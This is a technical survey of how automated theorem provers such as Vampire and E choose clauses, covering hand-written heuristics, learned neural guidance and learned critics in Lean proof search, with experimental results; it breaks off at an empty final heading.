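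Even on a single problem, varying the ratio during the search can beat the best fixed ratio. Rawson and Reger let the ratio wander at random in 10,000 runs on one TPTP problem. The best run needed 287 picks, compared with 330 for the best fixed ratio. They could identify that run only afterwards, so the experiment does not show how a prover would find a better order in advance.

They then let the ratio drift gradually towards or away from 1:1, which a prover can do. They added 18 versions of this to Vampire's schedule, a list of configurations that the prover tries in turn. None of the 18 solved more than the original schedule's 13,057 problems, but together they solved 134 that it had missed. Each version had its own 300 seconds, so some of those 134 solutions may be due more to the extra attempts than to the drifting ratio.

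Vampire's developers have largely stopped looking for one good configuration. Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025) write in *The Vampire Diary* that the prover has more than 200 options and behaves so chaotically that "even expert hunches often fail". They build schedules with a tool that tries random configurations on training problems and keeps those that complement one another. A configuration that solves few problems overall can still be included if it solves some that the others miss.

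### Layered selection

Weight is especially misleading in problems that involve arithmetic. Provers often handle numbers by adding axioms such as x + 0 = x to the assumptions. They then combine these axioms into many short, true and mostly irrelevant clauses, and selection by weight favours them. Gleiss and Suda (2020), in *Layered Clause Selection for Theory Reasoning*, tried to limit this without discarding any clauses.

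They assume that such theory axioms should make up at most one in d of the axioms behind a proof. If the derivation of a clause uses T theory axioms among A axioms in all, counting repeated uses, its distance from this target is

max(dT − A, 0).

The distance is the number of non-theory axioms that the derivation would still have to bring in to reach the expected mix. With d = 4, a clause derived from 5 axioms, 3 of them from the theory, has a distance of 7. A clause derived from 200 axioms, 100 of them from the theory, has a distance of 200, although its proportion of theory axioms is lower. Turning the second clause into part of a proof with the expected mix would take far more reasoning.

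The prover then groups the clauses. Tanel Tammet's prover GKC had already separated good clauses from bad ones and alternated between them, but Gleiss and Suda had trouble finding a ratio that worked well everywhere. They instead set up one group for clauses with a small distance and another for all waiting clauses, each with its own age and weight queues. The prover picks a clause with a large distance only when it is selecting from the full group and the clause comes first there by age or weight. Because every waiting clause is in the full group's age queue, a large distance can delay a clause but not exclude it.

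Gleiss and Suda tested this on 20,795 problems from SMT-LIB, a library of problems that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. They had already removed problems that Vampire's default configuration could prove in ten seconds without theory axioms or by age alone. The default configuration with the usual queues solved 886 of the remaining problems in ten seconds. Using two groups raised this to 1,112, and using four raised it to 1,176. The settings came from educated guesses and a randomised search, so part of the gain may reflect tuning to these problems.

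Adding the four groups to a full schedule with 500 seconds per problem brought a smaller benefit, raising the number of problems solved from 5,479 to 5,629. The layered schedule solved 344 problems that the original missed, but failed on 194 that the original solved.

In the longer paper, Gleiss and Suda apply the same idea to other features of a clause and report several failures. On 18,294 TPTP problems, grouping clauses by distance from the goal raised the number solved in ten seconds from 9,108 to 9,525. Using all four of their features at once solved only one more. Part of the reason may be the time spent managing so many queues, which rose from 0.32 to 1.75 seconds of each ten-second run on problems that no configuration solved.

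Gains on one library did not always carry over to another. Grouping clauses by how many case splits they depend on solved 52 more problems on TPTP but 37 fewer on SMT-LIB. A carefully tuned setting for another feature, the number of non-negated statements in a clause, solved 275 more problems on TPTP but 181 fewer on SMT-LIB.

The most striking result is on 103 software verification problems, where the number solved rose from 18 to 78. Gleiss and Suda knew from experience that proofs in this field need little arithmetic and few case distinctions, and chose features to match. But the 78 is the combined total of several configurations run for 60 seconds each, while the 18 comes from a single configuration, so extra running time may account for some of the difference.

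### Discarding clauses that will not be reached in time

Unlike layered selection, which keeps every clause, Vampire's limited resource strategy uses the time limit to decide which clauses to discard. Riazanov and Voronkov (2001) proposed the strategy in *Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning*, arguing that most users need a proof within a fixed time and that complete algorithms are not the best choice for them.

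Suppose a prover has five seconds left and takes a millisecond to process each clause it picks. It can process at most 5,000 more, so if 500,000 are waiting, at least 99% of those will still be waiting at the deadline. Kovács and Voronkov (2013) call such clauses "unreachable" in *First-Order Theorem Proving and Vampire*. Vampire measures how long each picked clause takes to process, which usually increases during a run, and estimates how many more it can process. It then adjusts a weight limit and discards clauses above it.

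Discarding waiting clauses saves time because the version of the given-clause algorithm that OTTER introduced uses them to simplify new clauses, and uses new clauses to simplify them. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) points out that this work is wasted on clauses the prover never picks. Waiting clauses can outnumber processed ones by more than a hundred to one. DISCOUNT left waiting clauses out of simplification altogether, which is faster but can miss a valuable simplified clause.

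Riazanov and Voronkov reported that the limited resource strategy significantly improved on both approaches under a time limit. Twelve years later, Kovács and Voronkov still found that it gave the best results in Vampire, although DISCOUNT's method came close.

The strategy can lose a proof if the estimate is wrong and the prover would have picked a discarded clause. Even a correct estimate carries some risk, because a clause that the prover would never have picked might still have simplified another one. As with the score-based filters described earlier, an empty waiting list no longer means that there is no proof.

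The strategy also makes heuristics harder to compare. Its estimate depends on measured time, so which clauses Vampire discards can depend on how busy the computer is, and repeated runs on the same problems can give quite different results. Gleiss and Suda therefore switched the strategy off for their main comparisons. Even then, two runs of one configuration solved 9,512 and 9,525 problems, so a difference of a dozen problems between two heuristics may be due to chance.

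## Experiments with learned clause selection

A prover can score each clause with a model trained on earlier proofs instead of counting symbols. In experiments, such models have let provers solve many more problems in the same time, but they are slow to run and their training labels are biased. Higher accuracy also does not always lead to more proofs, and a model trained on one library of problems often does badly on another.

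### Labels from found proofs

ENIGMA, a series of learned guidance systems for the prover E, learns from E's successful runs. Each clause that E picked is a positive example if it appears in the finished proof and a negative example otherwise. In *ENIGMA-NG*, Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019) obtained about 21,000 positive and 201,000 negative examples from 1,086 solved problems.

A clause with a negative label may still have been useful. The prover's two runs on the small problem about the square of a/b found different proofs, so they would label the derived clauses differently.

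| Clause | Run that favours short clauses | Run that picks the oldest clause |
|---|---|---|
| P | positive | negative |
| S | positive | negative |
| not S | positive | no label (never picked) |
| not Q | no label | positive |
| not Q, or not S | no label | positive |
| not Q, or not P | no label | negative |

The labels of P and S are reversed between the two runs, although the problem is the same. In the second run, "not Q, or not P" could have led to a proof just as short as the one the prover found. Its label is negative only because the prover had picked its counterpart, "not Q, or not S", one round earlier. A label therefore depends on the prover and heuristic that produced the proof, much as a step label from sampled continuations depends on the model that generated them.

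Researchers can correct some of these labels when they have several proofs. Chvalovský and colleagues removed about 3,000 negative examples from their neural network's training data because each matched a positive example for the same goal. *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021) averages conflicting labels instead. Neither method helps if no prover has found the alternative proof.

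Problems that no prover can solve contribute no labels, so the model learns from the easier part of a library. In 2019, Chvalovský and colleagues tested their models on 232 problems that E had solved only with the models' help. The best model, a set of decision trees, had correctly classified 99% of the positive and 93% of the negative training examples, but only 83% and 73% of those from the new problems. Part of the drop is ordinary overfitting. Accuracy may be lower still on problems that remain unsolved, but nobody can measure it without proofs.

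Guidance also changes the data for the next round of training. A well-guided prover avoids typical bad picks, so a model trained only on its runs sees few examples of them and may not learn to avoid them. To supply such examples, Deepire, Suda's guidance system for Vampire, adds the unguided prover's failed run on the same problem to the training data.

A model trained on correct labels can still perform poorly if one label is much more common than the other. Goertzel and colleagues trained the filter that evaluates a clause based on its parents on data with about 192 negative examples for every positive one. With the filter, E solved at most 111 of 300 test problems, compared with 159 without it. After they cut the negative examples to about four per positive one, E solved 165.

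### The first deep networks

In 2017, Loos, Irving and colleagues published *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, the first test of deep neural networks to guide search inside an automated theorem prover. They used first-order translations of 57,882 theorems from the library of Mizar, a proof assistant. Automated provers had already proved 32,521 (56%) of them, and most of those proofs served as training data. The network took a clause and the negated goal as input and estimated the probability that the proof would use the clause.

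E could carry out several hundred inference steps in the time the network needed to score one clause. A guided run often processed only 1% as many clauses as an unguided one, so it would have had to find proofs with about a hundredth as many clause selections to be as fast.

Using the network alone worked poorly. Alternating between the network and E's standard heuristic found many proofs after processing fewer clauses, but these runs stalled at around 7,500 processed clauses because they ran out of resources. Of the 25,361 theorems for which no prover had found a proof, the alternating version proved 383, while E without the network proved 458. For both, a second model chose which library facts to give the prover.

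Loos and colleagues therefore ran the alternating search for 20 minutes and then switched the network off for the last 10. They reasoned that a guided search might pick all the essential clauses but be too slow to combine them, and that a fast search could then finish the proof. With this setup, the best network proved 1,101 of the hard theorems, compared with 674 for the standard heuristic. Each figure combines the results for two ways of choosing the facts.

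Together, the experiments proved 1,866 of the hard theorems, raising the share of Mizar theorems with automatic proofs from 56% to 59%. The 674 theorems proved with the standard heuristic would have raised the share to 57%, so not all of the increase is due to the network.

### Accuracy, speed and proofs solved

Loos and colleagues found that a much faster, slightly less accurate network proved more hard theorems than their most accurate one. The most accurate network classified 81.5% of examples correctly in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and it proved 997 theorems. The faster network classified 80.3% correctly and proved 1,101.

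The ENIGMA experiments of 2019 show the same trade-off more clearly. Chvalovský and colleagues gave E ten seconds for each of 2,078 Mizar problems and compared three kinds of model. The linear model adds up weighted features of a clause, the decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the same features, and the neural network works directly on the clause's structure. The table gives speed as the number of clauses E generated in runs that found no proof, relative to E without a model.

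| Model | Speed | Solved with the model alone | Solved with the model and hand-written scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 1,086 |
| Linear | about 60% | 1,115 | 1,210 |
| Decision trees | about 40% | 1,231 | 1,256 |
| Neural network | 6% to 7% | 1,167 | 1,197 |

When used alone, the trees and the network each selected about 60% as many clauses as the unguided prover on problems that every version solved. The trees solved more problems because they were about six times faster. A little extra time can't explain the gains, since E without a model solved only 1,137 problems even in 300 seconds.

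The decision trees also lend some support to the old hand-written scores. The trees tested clause length more often than any other of the roughly 32,000 features in the training data.

A later experiment tested the effect of speed by running the same network on different hardware. Goertzel and colleagues first ran it on ordinary processors, and E solved 1,371 of 2,896 problems kept out of training. They then ran the network on four graphics cards and gave E roughly the same real time. E solved 1,529 problems, 158 more than before, and generated almost four times as many clauses on the problems that neither setup solved. Since the network was the same, the additional solutions came from extra computing power.

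Besides using graphics cards, a prover can save time by having the network score fewer clauses. Goertzel and colleagues also let fast decision trees discard unpromising clauses before the network scored the rest. This combination solved 1,602 of the problems in 30 seconds of processor time, while E's automatic schedule of hand-written strategies solved 1,020.

Deepire's network evaluates a clause only from the assumptions and inference rules used to derive it, ignoring the clause's content. This saves time because each new clause needs only a short calculation from the results already stored for its parents.

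The first Deepire experiments, in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, used problems from SMT-LIB. The network correctly classified 86% of the clauses that had appeared in proofs and 81% of those that had not. Yet when Vampire selected clauses using the network alone, it solved only a quarter as many problems as with its usual heuristic.

Such a network fails because a proof needs many clauses, and the chance of missing at least one grows with their number. If a proof has 20 clauses and the network independently recognises each with a probability of 86%, it recognises all 20 only 5% of the time. Suda found that most proofs contain a clause that the network rejects. The prover then selects that clause only after all the accepted ones, which include about a fifth of the useless clauses.

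Layered selection avoided most of this damage. Vampire alternated between picking from the accepted clauses and picking from the full waiting list, so it could still choose a rejected clause that was old or short. This version solved 37% to 41% more problems than Vampire's usual heuristic, even though the same network had made Vampire perform much worse when used alone.

Suda then applied Deepire to 57,880 Mizar problems, each with only the facts that the human proof had used. The unguided strategy solved 20,197 of them within ten seconds each. The results below are for three versions of the network that differed only in how many numbers they used to represent a clause. Validation loss measures the error on examples held back from training, so lower is better.

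| Numbers per clause | Validation loss | Share of time spent on the network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.455 | 33% | 25,484 |
| 128 | 0.455 | 38% | 25,805 |
| 256 | 0.452 | 49% | 25,287 |

The largest network had the lowest loss but solved the fewest problems, possibly because it was slow. Speed does not explain the difference between the networks with 64 and 128 numbers, which had the same loss, because the slower one solved 321 more problems. A classifier's average error does not measure everything that matters to the search, perhaps because rejecting one essential clause can do more harm than accepting many useless ones.

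Another result supports the same conclusion. The network normally receives an estimate of how far each assumption is from the goal. When Suda set all these distances to zero, the network probably accepted more clauses, and Vampire failed on 351 of the problems that the unguided strategy could solve, down from 521. It also solved fewer new problems, so the total hardly changed.

### Training in loops

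A guided prover finds new proofs, which can serve as training data for the next model. Deepire solved 26,014 problems with its best first-round network, which distinguished more of Mizar's axioms than the three networks in the table. After two more rounds with larger collections of proofs, it solved 28,947, which is 43% more than the unguided strategy solved.

Speed also affects training data. Goertzel and colleagues point out that a prover with a slow model solves fewer problems, so it produces less data for the next round of training. A weaker but faster model can eventually outperform a stronger, slower one because it has more proofs to learn from.

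By 2023, researchers had combined E and Vampire with ENIGMA, Deepire and learned selection of facts. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* reports automatic proofs of about 60% of Mizar theorems when the system chose the facts itself, and 75% when it received the facts used in the human proof. The earlier figure of 59% is not directly comparable because it counted proofs found in either setting.

### Suda's ranking network

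ENIGMA and the first versions of Deepire sort clauses into two classes. The network that Suda presented in 2025 ranks them instead. It has four parts:

- A graph neural network reads the whole problem once, before the search starts. It represents the problem as a network of linked clauses and symbols, and each item repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The result is a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every initial clause and every symbol.
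- A second network follows the derivation. It computes a new clause's embedding from those of its parents and the inference rule used.
- A third network follows the structure of the formula. It builds an embedding for f(a), for example, from those of f and a.
- A small final network combines the last two results with a few simple features, including age and weight, and returns a single score.

Only the first part processes the whole problem, which reduces computation. Vampire stores the embeddings it has computed, so each new clause takes only a few more steps.

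The training data record every waiting list, not just the picks. Suppose c and d are on the list at the same time, and c appears in the eventual proof but d does not. Training then adjusts the network towards

score(c) > score(d).

In the problem about a/b, the run that picks the oldest clause reaches a point where P, S, "not Q", "not S" and "not P" are all waiting. Of these, the proof it eventually finds uses only "not Q", so training raises that clause's score relative to the other four. This matches the prover's task of choosing among the clauses it has at that moment. But the rule inherits the bias of the labels, so training lowers the scores of S and "not S" even though the prover could also have completed a proof from them.

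Suda treats clause selection as a reinforcement learning problem. Vampire runs on the training problems, the network learns from the successful runs, and the improved network guides the next runs. Since Vampire's inference rules are sound, the network never learns from a false proof.

Suda divided 19,477 TPTP problems into a training set and a test set. Under the same short limit on computation, the guided prover solved 20% more test problems than the strategy it had first learned from, even though it spent about a third of its computation on the network.

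On average, the guided prover needed 5.5 times fewer picks than the unguided one to find a proof. If the network takes a third of the time budget and each pick otherwise takes as long as before, guidance saves time whenever it cuts the number of picks by more than a third. On 7.2% of the problems, however, the guided prover needed more picks than the unguided one.

The guided prover also solved 49 problems with no earlier solution recorded in TPTP, so the network had learned to do more than reproduce known proofs faster.

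The 2025 paper describes a method for giving some problems more weight during training, but Chvalovský and colleagues found in 2026 that a programming error had prevented those weights from having any effect. The reported results still stand, but they are not evidence for the weighting method.

### Whether a learned score needs a hand-written companion

The early experiments suggested that a learned score works best alongside a hand-written one, just as age and weight work best together. Loos and colleagues needed to use E's standard heuristic as well as their learned one, and the first Deepire network failed without Vampire's usual queues. All three ENIGMA models of 2019 did better when combined with a hand-written strategy. Goertzel and colleagues found that alternating between ENIGMA and a hand-written strategy typically beat ENIGMA alone.

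Suda's 2025 network is a clear exception to the familiar lesson, at least for short runs, because its single queue beats the hand-written heuristic.

The network receives age and weight as inputs, so it could have copied the old heuristics. But Chvalovský and colleagues describe the contribution of all its simple features, including these two, as small but measurable, so most of its advantage must come from its other parts.

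Suda's network may also benefit from using finer scores. A yes-or-no classifier leaves thousands of accepted clauses tied, and something else has to order them. In ENIGMA, E broke these ties by age, so even the "model alone" results in the table above relied partly on a hand-written rule. But finer scores are not enough by themselves. In 2019, Chvalovský and colleagues got worse results when they ordered clauses by their neural network's estimated probabilities than when they used two classes. Suda's network is trained differently, by comparing clauses waiting at the same time and repeatedly using runs that the network itself has guided. The experiments do not show how much each difference matters.

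A network with random initial settings guides proof search poorly, so the first round of training uses proofs found with Vampire's standard hand-written heuristic. Later rounds can go beyond these proofs, but the first round is limited to problems that the heuristic could solve.

Hand-written clause selection adds little once a prover has many guided strategies to choose from. In 2026, Chvalovský and colleagues ran two 20-day searches for complementary strategies, one with learned guidance and one without. The guided strategies solved 13,195 TPTP problems and the unguided ones solved 12,720. The two sets combined solved 13,247, only 52 more than the guided strategies alone.

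The same experiment shows that learned guidance also adds less to a large collection of strategies than to a single one. A schedule that could use both guided and unguided strategies solved 4.1% more problems in total than one limited to unguided strategies. The difference was larger early on, with the combined schedule solving 76.1% of the problems after about 12 seconds and the unguided one 67.8%, a relative improvement of 12.2%. The early gain may matter more than the final total to someone waiting for a proof.

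Guidance can make up for a less efficient set of inference rules. Vampire normally restricts its inferences to keep the number of clauses down. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed important restrictions, the share of TPTP problems it solved fell from 55.3% to 40.4%. Training a network for this version raised the share to 61.3%, still below the 70.3% that Vampire reached with both the restrictions and a trained network.

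### Moving to another library

A network that does well on new problems from one library may fail on problems from another. An early sign of this was that Deepire owed much of its success on Mizar to recognising particular axioms that appear in many problems. When Suda trained a network that could not tell the axioms apart, the advantage over the unguided strategy fell from 27.7% to 5.9%.

Suda's 2025 network computes its embeddings afresh for each problem, so it does not depend on named axioms and might transfer better. Chvalovský and colleagues tested this in 2026 with TPTP and with problems exported from three proof assistants, Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. They trained a separate network for each source and first measured its performance on problems from the same source. For the proof assistants, they used test problems held out from training.

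| Source | Problems in the evaluation | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training problems) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The Coq test was the strictest because its problems came from separate packages whose special symbols and lemmas did not appear in training. Guidance still nearly doubled the number of problems solved, though this gain was much smaller than the 248.3% gain on the training problems.

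As training went on, the networks got worse at problems from sources they had not been trained on. Almost every network eventually solved fewer of these problems than Vampire did without a network. The only exception was the TPTP network, which helped on Mizar problems. This benefit disappeared when Chvalovský and colleagues trained a network without the 1,840 TPTP problems that had been exported from Mizar.

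On one TPTP problem, the TPTP network ranked the last clause needed for the proof first in the waiting list, while the Coq network ranked it around position 8,000 in the same list. Chvalovský and colleagues often found that an unsuitable network misjudged many of the clauses in a proof.

They suspect that the networks respond to how each source translates its mathematics into first-order logic. Mizar and Isabelle, for instance, record an object's type differently, so similar mathematics can produce quite different graphs. This is plausible, but they did not find a single main cause when they studied individual problems.

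Learned guidance in an earlier system, NIAGRA, was reported to transfer successfully between libraries. Chvalovský and colleagues note that two of its three libraries came from Mizar and that the third was a selection of fewer than a thousand TPTP problems, chosen by unstated criteria. Those results do not establish that guidance transfers between very different sources.

Training on all four sources at once largely solved the problem. After 17 days, a single network of the same size matched the specialised network on TPTP, slightly beat the one for Isabelle, and reached 99.4% of specialised performance on Mizar and 95.3% on Coq. The network was therefore large enough to handle all four sources. This fix requires solved examples from each source in advance, so it gives no assurance that the network would perform well on a new source.

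## Experiments with learned critics in proof assistants

A language model can search for a proof in Lean one step at a time. The model proposes steps, Lean rejects the illegal ones, a learned critic ranks the remaining steps, and Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. The critic serves the same purpose as clause-level scores in first-order provers. In comparisons of the same system with and without its critic, the critic usually raised the share of theorems solved by a few percentage points. In one recent system, the critic saved money but slightly lowered the number of theorems solved.

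### Search over open goals

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, the statement the user wants to prove. A tactic is a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with new goals that together imply it. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Tactics work backwards from the statement, so a legal tactic can leave a false goal. First-order provers do not have this problem, because every clause they derive follows from the clauses they started with. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) point out in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that models often propose such tactics and then waste much of the search on goals that have no proof.

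Suppose the theorem is that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers, and the model proposes three steps. The critic gives each open goal a value between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the search can prove the goal. A step succeeds only if the search proves all the goals it leaves, so the value of a step is the product of their values. The theorem and its proof by induction come from Lample and colleagues. The other two steps and all the numbers are illustrative.

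| Proposed step | Lean's verdict | Open goals, with critic values | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assumption n ≤ m as it stands | rejected | – | – |
| Go through m | accepted | n + k ≤ m (0.7); m ≤ m + k (0.9) | 0.63 |
| Induction on k | accepted | n + 0 ≤ m + 0 (0.9); the step from k to k + 1 (0.6) | 0.54 |

A search that follows the highest value starts with the second step. A library theorem proves m ≤ m + k, which raises that goal's value to 1. The other goal, n + k ≤ m, is false when n = m and k = 1, and Lean rejects everything the model proposes for it. That goal's value drops to 0, which lowers the value of the whole step, and the search moves on to induction.

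The first goal of the induction is the assumption n ≤ m. For the second, the model uses the fact that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 exactly when a ≤ b, which reduces the goal to the induction hypothesis. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the proof. The critic overrated a false goal, but this only made the search longer.

Lample and colleagues also ran Lean's kernel after every step, because tactics sometimes generate incorrect proofs.

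Their actual search does not simply follow the highest value. For each step, it records the number of visits N and the average value Q that those visits produced. In Lean, it then picks the step with the largest

Q + c × P × √(total visits to the goal) / (1 + N),

where P is the probability that the language model gave the step and c is a constant. At first the model's probabilities largely determine the order, and the measured values take over as visits accumulate. The second term keeps growing for a step that the search neglects, so a low value delays a step but does not exclude it, much as an age queue protects old clauses.

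The search can still miss a proof. If Lean rejects every tactic the model proposes for a goal, the search marks the goal as invalid and drops the steps that depend on it. Lean checks each tactic reliably, but a tactic the model did not propose might have worked.

### The same system with and without its critic

Three later experiments can be compared with the one by Lample and colleagues. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how many steps a proof still needs. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) searches over complete but faulty proofs, using a critic to estimate which one is most worth repairing. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a general-purpose language model to rate partial proofs and to decide how much effort an unsolved theorem should get.

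The benchmarks range from library theorems to competition problems. Metamath is a proof system whose only rule is substitution, and Mathlib is Lean's main library. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, mostly from school competitions, and the version of PutnamBench used here has 660 from a university competition. Lample and colleagues built the Equations environment for identities such as the formula for sin(4x).

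| Experiment | Benchmark | Budget | Solved without critic | Solved with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues | Metamath, test theorems | 8 searches per theorem | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Lample and colleagues | Equations, 160 identities | all searches during training | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| George and colleagues | Mathlib, test theorems | 2 minutes, 32 samples | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter prover | PutnamBench | 256 attempts | 3.2% | 3.8% |
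| Li and colleagues, 32-billion-parameter prover | PutnamBench | 256 attempts | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Acharya and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 | miniF2F test | 5 attempts, then up to 10 rounds of 6 | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Acharya and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | miniF2F test | 5 attempts, then up to 10 rounds of 6 | 84.8% | 82.8% |

Lample and colleagues did not run their comparison of search with and without a critic in Lean, where experiments needed more computing power. Without the critic, every open goal had a value of 0.5, so a step with one open goal scored 0.5 and a step with two scored 0.25. The search therefore still preferred steps with fewer open goals, and the comparison measures what learned values add to that preference. Removing the critic also affected the training of the model that proposed tactics, because the two shared parameters and the proofs that the search found became training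 data. The comparison therefore includes the effect of changed proposals as well.

The critic's training labels mattered as much as having a critic. At the end of a search, many goals are neither proved nor ruled out. Lample and colleagues trained their critic to predict the average value that the search had reached for such a goal. When they labelled these goals 0 instead, the system solved 63.1% of the identities, fewer than with no critic. A label of 0 is too pessimistic because some of these goals have proofs that the search did not reach. The labels of clauses that a prover picked but did not use have a similar bias. On the Metamath test theorems, though, labelling the unresolved goals 0 worked just as well.

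The critic in *LeanProgress* was useful only in combination with the language model's own probabilities. George and colleagues ranked each partial proof by

α × (−2 × predicted remaining steps / largest possible number of steps) + (1 − α) × log-probability of the steps so far.

The parameter α sets how much the search relies on the critic, from not at all at 0 to entirely at 1. The search solved 45.2% of the theorems with α at 0.2 and 44.5% at 0.5, but only 18.5% at 1. Yet in its own test, the critic predicted the exact number of remaining steps for 75.8% of the states. It probably guided the search poorly on its own because all its training examples came from successful proofs, while a search also runs into many dead ends.

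The 3.8-point gain at the best setting is probably not due to chance, since results varied by less than a point between three runs. It is also larger than the 2.0 points George and colleagues gained by raising the number of samples from 32 to 128 with the critic in place.

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, found a similar benefit in Coq. Their example is the theorem that n + 0 = n. An older tool took the most probable first step, introducing n, and searched so deeply beneath it that it ran out of time before trying induction. The new critic also rated that first step better, estimating 4.0 remaining steps against 6.0 for induction. But one level further down, its lowest estimate was 6.1, so the search switched to induction and found the proof.

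On a test set of about 12,000 theorems, search guided by a learned critic proved 226 more theorems (9% more) than the original depth-first search, with the same model proposing tactics. Part of the gain may come from giving up depth-first search rather than from the critic's estimates.

In *Compile to Compress*, the search without a critic picks a failed proof at random, or starts afresh, and the prover tries again. The critic makes some choices more likely but rules none out. Most of the improvement came from training the prover to repair its own errors. With 256 attempts, the original 32-billion-parameter prover solved 41 PutnamBench problems, while the version trained on repairs solved 104 with random choices and 110 with the critic. With 64 attempts, the trained version solved 63 with or without the critic. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, a smaller prover solved 57 with the critic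 and 58 without it.

VERITAS misses some proofs because it drops partial proofs that its critic rates as infeasible and cuts the search from ten rounds to two when the critic puts a theorem's chance of success below 10%. Acharya and colleagues also ran the system without the critic. Using GPT-6 Luna, it then solved five more theorems, but the search phase cost 26% more. Using Claude Haiku 5.5, it solved only one more, and the search phase cost 41% more. The gain of one is within the variation between repeated runs, but the gain of five is probably real, since the full system solved between 202 and 204 theorems in three runs with GPT-6 Luna and the version without a critic solved 207.

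Proving the five additional theorems raised the cost of the whole search phase with GPT-6 Luna from $1.36 to $1.72, an increase of about seven cents per theorem. With the full system, proofs found by search had cost less than three cents each. Switching this critic off therefore makes sense for a user who wants as many proofs as possible, but not for one who wants the most proofs per dollar.

### Whether strong systems need a critic

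*BFS-Prover* (2025) gives the main argument for doing without a learned critic. It uses best-first search, which always continues the partial proof with the best score, and computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. The system solved 72.95% of the miniF2F test problems, a leading result at the time, and the paper concludes that complex tree search may not be necessary.

Ranking proofs by total probability puts long ones at a disadvantage. Ten steps at 50% each have a combined probability of about 0.1%, so they rank below a single step at 1%. BFS-Prover corrects for this by adjusting the score for length. Ranking by average log-probability per step, for example, would put the ten-step proof first. BFS-Prover also trained the language model on the model's own errors in Lean, which made it more likely to propose productive steps. The model's probabilities can then provide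 some of the information that a critic would otherwise supply.

This result shows that a system could do well without a critic, though a critic might still have improved it. In *LeanProgress*, the critic improved a best-first search that had relied on probabilities alone. Some of that gain might disappear in a search that adjusts for length, because that adjustment and a low estimate of remaining steps both move long, nearly finished proofs up the ranking.

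Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a learned critic. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a network that both proposes tactics and estimates the value of each new proof state. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search tree records that all of them must be proved. Through reinforcement learning over millions of attempts, the network gradually learned to distinguish promising paths from dead ends.

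AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). This result doesn't measure the critic's contribution, because AlphaProof also trained on a large collection of automatically formalized problems and kept training on the specific problem it was trying to solve.

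### Estimating what a proof will cost

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to predict how much it will cost to finish a proof instead of how likely the search is to succeed. A language model reads an open goal and places it in one of seven cost ranges, from under 1.6 cents to over 51.2 cents. The search adds up the predicted costs of the goals that a step leaves open, then decides whether to keep the step or ask the model for a different one.

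On one problem from the 1972 Putnam competition, the critic estimated that proving the theorem would cost $0.72. The model's first plan left three goals with a total estimated cost of $1.54. LEVER replans when the current plan's estimated cost is more than 1.85 times the estimate for a fresh attempt. The threshold here was $1.33, so LEVER rejected the first plan before working on any of the goals. The second plan left two goals with a total estimated cost of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. Jain and colleagues say that such cases are rare and that a new plan does not always save money.

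The factor of 1.85 comes from calibration. Jain and colleagues set aside 20 problems and measured two quantities:

- σ is the spread in cost between repeated attempts at the same goal. They made six attempts at each of 162 goals and found a typical spread of a factor of 1.85. A smaller difference between two plans may be due to chance.
- ρ is the critic's prediction error. They measured it on 64 goals from problems that had not supplied the examples in the critic's prompt. The critic chose the right price range for 34% of these goals and was at most one range off for 75%. On average, its predictions were too low by a factor of 1.53.

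These two measurements also determine how quickly actual costs override a prediction. If the critic predicts V₀ and k attempts turn out to cost v₁ to vₖ, the new estimate V satisfies

log V = (n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k), with n = σ²/ρ².

The prediction therefore counts as much as n attempts. For example, if n is 1, a prediction of 10 cents and a first attempt that costs 40 cents give a new estimate of 20 cents. A less accurate critic has a larger ρ and a smaller n, so its predictions count for less.

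LEVER can also search for proofs with other qualities. Jain and colleagues wanted proofs that stay close to the subject of the theorem, so they counted references to library theorems from other subjects. The search became unstable and its graphs grew huge when they used 0 as the estimate for open goals, an optimistic but natural choice because a proof may need no such references.

Suppose the current plan contains three outside references. If the estimate for a fresh attempt is 0, starting again looks better, and usually will after the next attempt too. Estimates that are never too high work well in classical search, where each goal has a fixed set of steps. A language model can always produce another plan, so an estimate that is too low can keep the search starting over, just as an endless supply of highly ranked clauses can keep a prover from reaching the ones it needs.

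Jain and colleagues replaced the 0 with a constant 4, the 25th percentile among goals from the calibration problems. A plan with three outside references then scores better than a fresh start. On 20 problems, LEVER's proofs averaged 42% fewer outside references than a baseline agent's. The constant is the same for every goal, so this part of the search needed only an estimate of roughly the right size.

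In the main test, LEVER had a budget of $3 for each of 80 fairly hard PutnamBench problems. It solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, compared with 80.0% at $1.44 for an agent that used the same language model in a single long conversation. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to LEVER's shorter conversations, which let it read less than half as much text per problem. The comparison therefore does not show how much the critic contributed.

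### When a critic earns its cost

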